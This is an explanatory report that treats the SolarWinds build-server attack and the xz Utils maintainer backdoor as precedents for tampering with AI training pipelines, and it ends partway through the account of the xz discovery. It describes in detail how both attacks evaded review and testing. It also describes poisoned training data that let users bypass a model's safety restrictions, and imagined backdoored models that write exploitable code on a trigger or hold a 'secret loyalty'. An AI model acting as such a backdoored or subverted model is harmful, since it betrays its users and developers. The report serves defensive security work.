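# SolarWinds and the xz Utils Backdoor as Precedents for Tampering with AI Training Pipelines

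## How software builds and model training work, and where each can be tampered with

A software supply chain is the sequence of steps that turns programmers' code into the program people run, along with all the outside code that goes into that program. In a supply-chain attack, someone alters the program partway through this sequence, and users then install the altered version themselves, usually as a routine update. An intrusion at one popular library or build server can compromise thousands of organisations, according to *Software Supply-Chain Security*, a Portland State University course page.

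In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders put malware on the machine that built a widely used network-monitoring product. Each time the company compiled the product, the malware inserted a backdoor, a hidden function that gives whoever planted it access or control. In the xz attack of 2024, a contributor who had spent over two years earning the trust of a small volunteer project used that trust to plant a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression library present on most Linux systems.

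AI models also pass through a long chain of people, files and machines before anyone uses them. Google (2023) compared training a model to a "build", the automatic process that turns source code into a program. If the comparison holds, AI developers can borrow protections that software engineers already have. But training produces weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model does, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, so it is unclear which software protections still work for them.

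### From source code to an installed program

The programmers of a small program that backs up a user's files, for example, keep its source code, the human-readable instructions, in a repository that records every change and who made it. Ideally, a second programmer reads each change before it goes in. The project's maintainers have the authority to accept changes and publish releases.

The program uses a compression library that other people wrote to shrink files before storing them. The library is a dependency, which is outside software that a program needs to work. It may have dependencies of its own, which may have others. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that Log4j, a Java component with a notorious security flaw, sat as many as twelve layers down in some software.

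For each release, a build server fetches the source code and its dependencies and runs a compiler, which translates the source into machine instructions. The resulting file is called an artifact, a term that also covers the output of a training run. Machine instructions are much harder to review than source code, so an attacker who makes a change during the build can leave the reviewed source clean.

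The publisher then computes a hash of the file and signs the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a file. If the publisher signs the "hello" file and an attacker swaps in the "Hello" file, the user's computer finds that the signature does not match and rejects the update.

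A signature protects a file only against changes made after signing. In early 2026, attackers got into the automated release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models, and published a version that stole users' cloud credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a compromised pipeline like this can issue valid signatures, because the legitimate build system did produce the file.

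Attackers have struck at most of the other links too. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting the software supply chain, gives a known case for each:

- A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor.
- Intruders broke into the server holding the source of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes.
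- At SolarWinds the intruders attacked the build itself.
- At Codecov, which makes a code-testing tool, an attacker bypassed the build and used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which customers downloaded the tool.

The specification separates source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source reflects what its producer intended and that nobody changed it after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package was built from that source and the correct dependencies, following the intended recipe, and that nobody altered it along the way.

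### From raw data to a released model

The companies with the best-known models keep their training data and methods private (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*), so fully open models give the clearest view of training. One of these is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The raw material was text from web pages, academic papers and code repositories. Software cleaned it and removed duplicates, leaving a pool of 9 trillion tokens, which are the words and word fragments a model processes. The developers drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool, repeating some of the better material. The filtering software needs as much protection as the data, because a small change to its rules alters what the model learns without changing the original sources or the training code.

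Training starts from random weights. The training code feeds in a batch of text, the model predicts each next token, and the code measures how far off the predictions were. An algorithm called the optimizer then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For the larger Olmo 3 model, each batch held about 8 million tokens and the main stage covered 5.5 trillion, so the optimizer adjusted the weights well over 600,000 times.

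Settings control the whole training process. The learning rate sets how much each round changes the weights, and a seed, the starting number for a random-number generator, can fix the order of the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how much the choice of seed matters.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* ran one stage of training for the earlier OLMo 2 with its published settings, including a seed of 42. The code used that seed to shuffle the list of data chunks once, and update *u* then read 512 chunks from the shuffled list, starting at position 512(*u* − 1). Because the run ended after 97.1% of the chunks, a different seed would have changed which texts the model never saw, as well as the order of the texts.

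Training runs on a cluster of accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic in parallel. Olmo 3's main stage took about 9.5 days on 512 of them and another 35 days on 1,024. The training code depends on a great deal of software written by other people. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects, typical of those used to build and run AI systems, to 11,508 packages containing about 392 million lines of code in total.

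Machines in a large cluster fail often, so the training code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state that includes the weights, the optimizer's state and the random-number seeds (*MoFa*, 2025). After a failure, the job loads the last checkpoint and continues. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, puts the failure rate at that scale at one every 18 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole job, as it does with the usual method, the job would reload about 80 times a day. An attacker who can replace the stored file could tamper with the run at any reload, so Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint in long runs on shared machines.

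Pretraining, the main stage, is followed by shorter ones. Olmo 3 went through one stage on selected high-quality data and another on long documents. In post-training, it then learned from example answers, next from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from an earlier stage, though the path can branch. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, the developers trained five specialist versions separately, then merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. The whole family's release includes 380 checkpoints from 58 training runs.

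Other teams often start from a downloaded checkpoint, as the OLMo 2 researchers did, which makes the checkpoint a dependency much like the compression library. Developers also evaluate checkpoints throughout training to decide which settings to keep and which version to release. Someone who could falsify those results could influence the choice without changing any weights. Finally, developers may compress the chosen model, which creates another file, before they upload it to a public hub or run it on their own servers.

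### Where the comparison is loose

| Software | Model training | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data | Loose | People can review code line by line, but not trillions of tokens |
| Dependencies | Software libraries, downloaded datasets and checkpoints | Close for libraries, loose for the rest | Datasets often change without a new version number, and a checkpoint's contents are unreadable |
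| Compiler | Training code and settings | Loose | A compiler translates instructions that someone wrote; training code derives behaviour from data |
| Build server | Training cluster | Loose | A training run can last weeks, restart many times and take in new material on the way |
| Program | Weights | Loose | Experts can take a compiled program apart; they cannot work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights |
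| Signature on a program | Hash and signature of a checkpoint | Close for the file, loose for its origin | Both expose later changes, but neither shows how the weights came about |

Chaudhuri and colleagues draw a similar comparison. Software teams usually build from a script on a dedicated system, while training often involves improvised steps across several systems, with no central configuration that records them all. Restarting a training run is also expensive, so many training libraries let staff feed new data or code into a job that is already running. This gives an attacker more ways in than a normal build does.

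The weights are the hardest part to inspect. Salpekar and colleagues traced one hardware fault to 32 consecutive numbers in a model of two trillion, but those numbers had suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and a deliberate change could be less conspicuous. An independent party can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing hashes, but two training runs with the same inputs usually produce slightly different weights, so their hashes won't match.

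Signing a model is still useful because it lets users check that they have exactly the model its developers created. Google (2025) released a tool for this with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google's guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy, and at SolarWinds the equivalent infrastructure, the build system, was compromised.

Researchers disagree about how much of the tooling for securing traditional software carries over to AI. Chaudhuri and colleagues see "no need to reinvent the wheel", while Cesarano and Monperrus write that the integrity mechanisms of traditional software "do not transfer to AI systems". In practice, their positions are closer than these quotations suggest. Chaudhuri's team at Google concedes that the stricter levels of SLSA are hard to reach for models, because training is long and difficult to isolate. Cesarano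 and Monperrus would still use ordinary hashes for steps that repeat exactly, such as preparing data and compressing the finished model. Their objection applies to the training step, where a poisoned run can still have a valid record.

### Stealing a model and secretly changing it

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised changes). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. Tampering breaches integrity, and the developer may then distribute the altered model to every customer.

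Protecting a model against theft does not necessarily protect it against tampering. RAND (2024) notes that the weights of advanced models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But someone who wants to change a model may need to insert only a little material. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that no comparable framework exists for integrity.

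Data poisoning, which requires no break-in, means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety restrictions.

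Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish two aims, sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of catching it. Subversion makes the model serve someone else. The SolarWinds and xz backdoors were subversion in this sense, because the attackers wanted access to the machines running the software and had good reason to keep the software working.

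A subverted model might show a political slant everywhere, which Banerjee and Aarne consider relatively easy to detect. It might instead have a backdoor that stays inactive until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. They imagine a coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors, and keeps the bugs rare enough to pass for normal mistakes. The most sophisticated form they describe is a "secret loyalty", in which the model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations without a trigger, so testers have no single input to look for.

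## The SolarWinds attack: malware on the build server

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that lets IT staff monitor the servers, firewalls and other devices on a network from one screen. Between March and June 2020 the company released three versions of Orion that contained a backdoor. The backdoor never appeared in the company's source code repository, because the intruders' malware added it on the build server.

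The intruders worked for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Russia denies involvement. Investigators gave the name SUNSPOT to the malware on SolarWinds' build server and SUNBURST to the backdoor that went out to customers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders gain access to SolarWinds' network |
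| October 2019 | An Orion release carries their harmless test code |
| 20 February 2020 | They compile SUNSPOT |
| 24 March 2020 | SolarWinds signs an Orion file containing SUNBURST |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | The security company FireEye notices a break-in on its own network |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds that Orion contains a backdoor |
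| 13 December 2020 | Both companies make the attack public |

### Preparation and a harmless test

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity found so far to September 2019, and press reports such as Krebs on Security (2021) gave 4 September as the date of the break-in. Four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* put the start earlier, reporting that the intruders had used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before their first test in October 2019.

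The intruders seem to have spent much of that time learning how SolarWinds made Orion. The company found that they had gathered and moved files that it believes contained source code, though it could not recover the contents. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, concludes in *SUNSPOT* that the intruders understood Orion's build process before they developed the tool to tamper with it.

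The intruders' first insertion did no damage. In NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, Adam Meyers, who led CrowdStrike's work on the case, traced the code to 12 September 2019 and said it checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor, then returned a zero or a one. The intruders wanted to know whether code added during the build would appear in a signed release that customers could download. It did, and a programmer who came across it would have seen nothing obviously malicious. The tests continued into November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*, and the intruders returned with the finished tool in February 2020.

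### How SUNSPOT altered the build

SUNSPOT changed one file in the build server's copy of the source code for as long as the build lasted. CrowdStrike's analysis gives the sequence:

1. A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the server booted. Its file name, taskhostsvc.exe, made it look like part of Windows.
2. Every second, SUNSPOT searched the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that carries out builds.
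3. When it found one, it read the tool's memory to see which project the tool was building, and continued only if the project was Orion.
4. It computed the hash of the source file it meant to replace, InventoryManager.cs, and the hash of its own replacement. Both had to match values stored inside SUNSPOT.
5. It saved a copy of the original file and put the backdoored version in its place, under the same name. The compiler then read the backdoored version as if it were SolarWinds' own code.
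6. It waited for MsBuild.exe to finish, restored the original file and deleted the spare copy.

The one-second interval mattered because the malware had to swap the file before the compiler read it. With a longer interval, the malware could have acted too late, leaving Orion without the intruders' code.

A failed build was the greatest danger to the intruders, because programmers would have looked for the cause. Compiler error messages usually include the name of the file where compilation stopped, and at SolarWinds that file could have been the intruders' version of InventoryManager.cs.

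The hash checks reduced this risk. The intruders had based their replacement on one version of InventoryManager.cs. If a SolarWinds programmer later renamed a function in that file and updated the rest of Orion to match, the replacement would still use the old name, and the build would probably fail. To avoid this, SUNSPOT left the build alone if the original file's hash had changed. The intruders would rather miss a chance to insert the backdoor than cause an error that someone would investigate. SUNSPOT stored the replacement in encrypted form, and the second hash check guarded against a decryption fault that could have filled the source file with garbage.

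A successful build can still produce warnings, such as one about an unused variable, and programmers may read the log that records them. The intruders therefore surrounded their code with instructions telling the compiler not to report warnings there. They also made the backdoor run in the background and discard its start-up errors, so those errors would be less likely to crash Orion and prompt a complaint.

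If the intruders had killed SUNSPOT halfway through a swap, they might have left a half-changed source file behind. CrowdStrike found a separate stop signal that made SUNSPOT finish any swap in progress before it quit. SUNSPOT also restored the original file after every build, so anyone who later compared the server's source code with the repository would find no difference.

Little of the attack was specific to Orion. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, testified at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that changing the build process instead of the source code made the attack easier to reuse elsewhere. Meyers told NPR that the intruders could have reconfigured the code for any number of products. An intruder on a training cluster might similarly swap a script or data file just before the training job read it.

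### What SUNBURST did after installation

SUNBURST consisted of roughly 4,000 lines of code inside an ordinary Orion component. The attackers named this code after the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine part of the product. Once a customer installed the update, Orion itself loaded the backdoor.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that SUNBURST picked a random threshold of 12 to 14 days and stayed inactive until its file was at least that old. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (2021), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how SUNBURST then checked its surroundings. The malware stopped if the computer did not belong to an organisation's Windows network, or if that network's name contained "test" or "SolarWinds" or appeared on a list of names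 common in test laboratories. It also stopped if it could not look up a SolarWinds web address, because further attempts to reach the internet from an isolated network might have raised an alarm.

Next SUNBURST looked for security software. Its list covered more than a hundred programs, which it stored as hashes so that an analyst reading the code would not see their names. Its response depended on what it found:

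- For analysis tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic, and for some monitoring products, it exited and tried again later.
- For certain security services, including Windows Defender and products from CrowdStrike and FireEye, it changed a Windows setting to stop them from starting after the next reboot. It then exited and carried on at a later attempt.

Pearce notes that malware often avoids analysts' tools but seldom checks for so many of them. Even more rarely does malware abandon a computer because of an ordinary security product, as this malware did. Pearce takes this as a sign that the intruders hoped to keep the backdoor for a long time.

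If the computer passed these checks, SUNBURST contacted its operators through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. It generated a name ending in avsvmcloud.com and requested the matching address. The first part of the name identified the computer and could also contain an encoded version of the organisation's network name. The intruders controlled the server that answered, so they received these details about each possible target. Depending on the address they sent back, SUNBURST shut down permanently, waited, or prepared for direct contact.

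For chosen targets, SUNBURST switched to ordinary web traffic that imitated Orion's own messages. The intruders hid their commands in strings of letters and digits, inside replies that resembled routine software data. These commands let them list files, copy a program onto the computer and run it, change Windows settings or restart the machine. They usually needed this access only briefly. FireEye found that they preferred to obtain genuine login details, return posing as employees and then delete their backdoors.

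### Who received the backdoor and who was attacked

About 33,000 organisations used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed a backdoored version, according to a company filing quoted by Krebs on Security (2020). SolarWinds later complained that reporters were treating 18,000 as the number of victims, when it was a count of downloads of the affected versions. Some customers never installed what they downloaded, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach its operators.

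SolarWinds estimated from a sample of DNS records that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, less than one in 180 of the maximum number of downloads. Mandia told the Senate that Microsoft had identified about 60 victim organisations and the government about 100. These counts may not cover exactly the same victims, since the committee's chairman said that some victims did not use SolarWinds products at all. According to NPR, the victims included Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the US Treasury, Justice and Energy departments, and the Pentagon.

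This restraint probably helped to keep the attack secret. Every further break-in would have given another security team a chance to notice something.

### How FireEye found it

FireEye, which investigates break-ins for other organisations, was itself broken into in 2020. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told two House committees that the discovery began in late November, when an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, but the security team checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered one.

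More than 100 FireEye staff investigated the breach. They learned that the intruders had stolen tools the company used to test its customers' defences, and FireEye announced the theft on 8 December. The investigators still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace they could find was on a server running Orion, so they took the software apart.

The update held 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were executable, and Mandia told the Senate that his staff had more than a million lines of low-level machine code to go through. They turned to the update only after following up every other lead, and Mandia called it "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". Few customers could have done this work, and even fewer would have had a reason to start it. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a shutdown feature in SUNBURST, while SolarWinds issued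 corrected versions of Orion within three days of learning of the attack.

SolarWinds still had to find out how the backdoor got into Orion. Its investigators searched the development servers until a programmer noticed a switched-off virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The virtual machine contained the compiled malicious code, a KPMG investigator recalled in TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike published their findings on SUNSPOT on 11 January 2021.

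Two other companies had nearly discovered the attack earlier. In July 2020 the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what it thought might be a bad Orion update, NPR reports. It removed the intruders but felt it had too little evidence to alert SolarWinds. A few months later the security company Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. Palo Alto Networks and SolarWinds investigated together but could not find the cause, and they closed the case.

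### Why the usual controls did not stop it

**Source review** would not have caught the malware, even with more or better reviewers, because the intruders never modified the repository. Meyers told NPR that they timed the swap to happen after companies usually audit their code.

SolarWinds applied **code signing** to the finished Orion component, after SUNBURST was already inside, so the intruders didn't need to steal the company's key or forge a signature. The signature was valid, and customers took it to mean that the file was safe. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' new chief executive conceded that code-signing practices "have proven to be inadequate".

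It would have been useful to check that the compiled program matched the source code in the repository before signing it. After the attack, SolarWinds added such checks and redesigned its build system to compile the software in three separate environments and compare the results.

Testing was unlikely to reveal SUNBURST, because Orion still worked. To see the backdoor act, a tester would have had to run the update for about two weeks on an internet-connected computer, in a network with an ordinary company name and with none of the listed analysis tools running, and then notice one odd DNS request among many normal ones. SolarWinds' own staff were even less likely to see it, because the backdoor would not run on networks with the company's name.

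**Customers' own checks** failed to detect the backdoor. According to NPR, the federal government's intrusion-detection system, Einstein, recognised only known threats and did not scan software updates. Network monitoring was little better, because SUNBURST's messages looked like Orion's and the intruders mostly used internet addresses in the victim's own country. Customers who installed updates promptly, as security experts advise, received the backdoor.

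One simple precaution, running Orion without internet access, protected customers even if they did not recognise the malware. Ramakrishna told the Senate that Orion did not need internet access to run, and on servers set up without it SUNBURST never opened a connection to its operators.

### What remains unknown about the break-in

SolarWinds has not established when or how the intruders first entered its network. In May 2021 the company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, leaving three leading possibilities: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the hackers came in through the company's virtual private network, which staff use to connect from outside, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary, *Judge Curtails SEC’s Cybersecurity Claims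 Against SolarWinds, Setting Precedent for Future Cases*. Even if correct, that would not explain how the hackers got past the network's login.

The press paid much attention to a password, "solarwinds123", that a researcher had found on a public message board. SolarWinds' head of security told NPR that the password belonged to a file-transfer site and had nothing to do with the attack. Investigators know in detail what the intruders did on the build server, but they have not confirmed how the intruders got in, so nobody can say which single precaution would have kept them out.

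The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023 over the company's statements and internal controls, but a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The agency dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again (SEC notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).

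## The xz attack: a trusted maintainer adds a backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, built around a library called liblzma. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. Linux distributions, the versions of Linux that people install, use XZ Utils to unpack software and to load the core of the operating system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in two of these distributions, Debian and Ubuntu, use it.

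In February 2024 the project's second maintainer, who went by the name Jia Tan, published a version containing a backdoor. The backdoor would have let the attackers run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Jia Tan could already publish releases, so the attackers did not need to break into the project's machines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends the project a first patch (a proposed change) |
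| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the repository directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan builds a release, version 5.4.2, for the first time |
| 22 June 2023 | "Hans Jansen" contributes a feature that the backdoor later needs |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds test files with code hidden inside |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0, with the backdoor |
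| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.1, with a corrected backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, privately warns Debian and other distributions |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund makes the backdoor public |

Russ Cox, a Google researcher, pieced this sequence together from emails and repository records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

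Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. Jia Tan's first patch added a small settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, appeared to fix a problem that made two builds of the same source differ. Reproducible builds, which come out identical, help outsiders notice tampering, so the patch strengthened a defence against it. More patches followed, and Cox considers them harmless even in retrospect.

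In late April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were too limited, that something would have to change, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

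Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer, and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mainly because of long-term mental health problems. He reminded the mailing list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over one of xz's two versions. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week later Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

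In the emails that Cox quotes, neither complainer proposed Jia Tan as the new maintainer. They only had to make Collin feel he needed help, because Jia Tan was the volunteer already helping him.

The handover from Collin to Jia Tan took months. In November 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports so that messages reached both of them. By the end of December Jia Tan could commit, or add changes to the repository, without going through him. In January 2023 Collin built his last release before the attack, and Jia Tan built the next one in March.

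Jia Tan did a lot of real work on the project. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages and found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translations than code. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, reviewed other people's changes and set up the project's pages on GitHub, where it moved its code. Only eight commits were malicious. Przymus and Durieux conclude that even in hindsight this record is hard to distinguish from a keen volunteer's.

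Collin read at least some of Jia Tan's changes before accepting them. After the attack he went back through Jia Tan's commits one by one, and his notes from that review, on the project's website, Tukaani, describe an ordinary collaboration. Collin had fixed a memory leak, tidied up Jia Tan's code and reversed a change he disliked. On some matters of style, Jia Tan insisted until Collin gave in. Collin's reviews were good at catching honest mistakes, but Jia Tan's malicious changes did not look like mistakes.

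In November 2021, Jia Tan persuaded the maintainers of libarchive, another compression project, to replace a safe function for printing text with a less safe one. This may have been a trial run for the xz attack. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls the change the first suspicious commit but says it is uncertain whether it was related to that attack.

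### Who was behind the accounts

Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that nobody may ever do so. Most researchers treat Kumar and Ens as fake identities that the same attackers created, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in data leaked from hacked websites, and neither account wrote to the list again after the summer of 2022. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, adds that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes and used similar address formats. Przymus and Durieux looked for direct links between Jia Tan and other accounts and found none.

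The role of Hans Jansen, who contributed the feature that the backdoor needed, is also unclear. The patch was a plausible improvement, and Przymus and Durieux leave open whether it was genuine. But Jansen had no other online presence and returned nine months later to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored version, which makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

Securelist offers three explanations of the whole affair:

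- A small team ran the operation for about three years.
- One person did it, using several identities.
- Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024, and the complaints of 2022 were a coincidence.

The malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan did not usually work. That could mean a second person was using the account, or that Jia Tan was in a hurry. Some commentators also read clues into the time zones recorded with the commits, but Collin gives ordinary explanations for them, such as the two maintainers agreeing to enter changes in each other's names. The third explanation relies on the most coincidence, since it requires several people with no other trace online to have turned up by chance and helped the attack.

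Who paid for the work is also unknown. The patience and skill involved are consistent with an intelligence service, but there is no public attribution comparable to the US government's finding that Russia's SVR was responsible for the SolarWinds attack.

### Preparing the library and its tests

Jansen's June 2023 patches changed how liblzma calculates the CRC, a checksum that xz uses to detect damaged files. Some processors can calculate it faster than others, so the patches let liblzma choose the best version of the function for the machine it was running on. They used a feature called ifunc, short for "indirect function". When a program starts, a small piece of code called the resolver picks the version to use. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them.

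The speed gain was small, but the attackers could exploit the resolver's timing. A program that uses shared libraries keeps a table of the addresses of the library functions it uses. Many programs fill in this table at start-up and then make it read-only, so that an intruder cannot redirect a function later. Resolvers run before the table becomes read-only, so malicious code in liblzma's resolver could redirect any function in the table, including functions unrelated to compression.

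Jia Tan also gained influence over some of the project's automated testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service repeatedly feeds unusual inputs to important open-source programs to try to make them fail. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became the main contact for its bug reports on xz. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch ifunc off when testing xz, explaining that it clashed with a tool for finding memory errors.

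According to Lins and colleagues, an automatic check marked the request as ready to merge because it came from a listed contact who had contributed before. The change then went through quickly. A Google engineer later explained that the approval was automatic because OSS-Fuzz recognised Jia Tan as a maintainer of xz, and that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests. The clash seems to have been real, and Cox notes that the change may have been innocent by itself. The change stopped OSS-Fuzz from running the mechanism the backdoor would depend on.

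### Code in the test files, a switch in the tarball

A compression library needs damaged files to test how it handles errors. According to a note in xz's test folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, programmers had made many of the test files by hand, byte by byte, so those files had no readable source. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several more test files. Two of them, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, contained the backdoor in scrambled form.

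These files did nothing until a script extracted the code. Jia Tan put that script in the release tarball, the archive of source files that a maintainer publishes for each release. Most distributions built xz from the tarball, not the repository. Tarballs often contain build scripts that the repository lacks, because standard tools generate them for the release, so an extra script attracted no attention. Jia Tan modified one such script, build-to-host.m4, and also raised its version number and updated its copyright year. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), a statement by Collin, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored tarballs and that the triggering code was never in the repository.

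Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) follows the extraction line by line. In outline:

1. When a distribution began to build xz, the altered script searched the source folder for a file containing a certain pattern. Only the supposedly corrupt test file matched.
2. The script swapped a few characters in that file, such as tabs for spaces. This repaired the file, which then decompressed into a second, short script.
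3. The short script decompressed the other test file and went through it throwing away 1,024 bytes, keeping the next 2,048, and so on. It dropped the start of what was left, undid a simple cipher and decompressed the result, which gave a third and much longer script.
4. The long script checked its surroundings. It continued only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with a particular compiler, with ifunc switched on, and during the build of a package in the Debian or Red Hat format.
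5. If all the checks passed, it edited the build instructions so that the build also took the compiled backdoor out of the test file and joined it to liblzma.

If a check failed, the script stopped and the build produced a clean library. A programmer who compiled xz themselves to investigate a problem would therefore usually have got a copy without the backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that revealed the attack, Freund (2024) suspected that the package check was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. SUNSPOT had similarly modified a build only if it was for the right product and contained the expected source file.

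### From a compression library to the login server

The attackers targeted SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux server remotely. The OpenSSH project develops sshd, the program that handles these logins. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, so the backdoor had to reach sshd indirectly, through two libraries.

Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd when it is ready. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. When the modified sshd starts, it loads libsystemd to send this notification, and libsystemd in turn loaded the compression library liblzma into the same process. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so the backdoor could not reach sshd on those distributions.

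Once loaded, the malicious resolver waited for sshd to look up a function named RSA_public_decrypt, then put the address of its own code in the table instead. The table then became read-only, which protected the attackers' change. When somebody tries to log in with a certain type of key, sshd uses this function to check the signature before granting or refusing access.

To use the backdoor, an attacker would connect with a specially made certificate. It contained an encrypted command inside a large number that normally forms part of a public key. The backdoor decrypted the command and checked that it had been signed with a particular private key. The backdoor contained only the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not make them, so even someone with a complete copy of the code could not use it to break in.

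Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, a later technical analysis, found further precautions. Each signature also covered a fingerprint of the server it was meant for, so a researcher who recorded a command could not reuse it on a different server. The attackers had scattered the public key through 456 ordinary-looking machine instructions. The backdoor could alter the server's logs to make the attacker's successful login appear as a failed attempt.

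An early analysis by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, which Patrakov (2024) reposted in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, concluded that the backdoor only ran commands and did not bypass the login. Securelist later found that it could do both, and that an attacker could log in with any password. Valsorda had also noticed that sshd behaved normally when the signature was wrong, so a security team without the key could not scan the internet for infected servers. A backdoored model is similarly hard to detect for testers who do not know its trigger.

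### How Freund found it

Andres Freund develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft. In the weeks before he discovered the backdoor, he noticed that SSH logins on computers running Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory faults.

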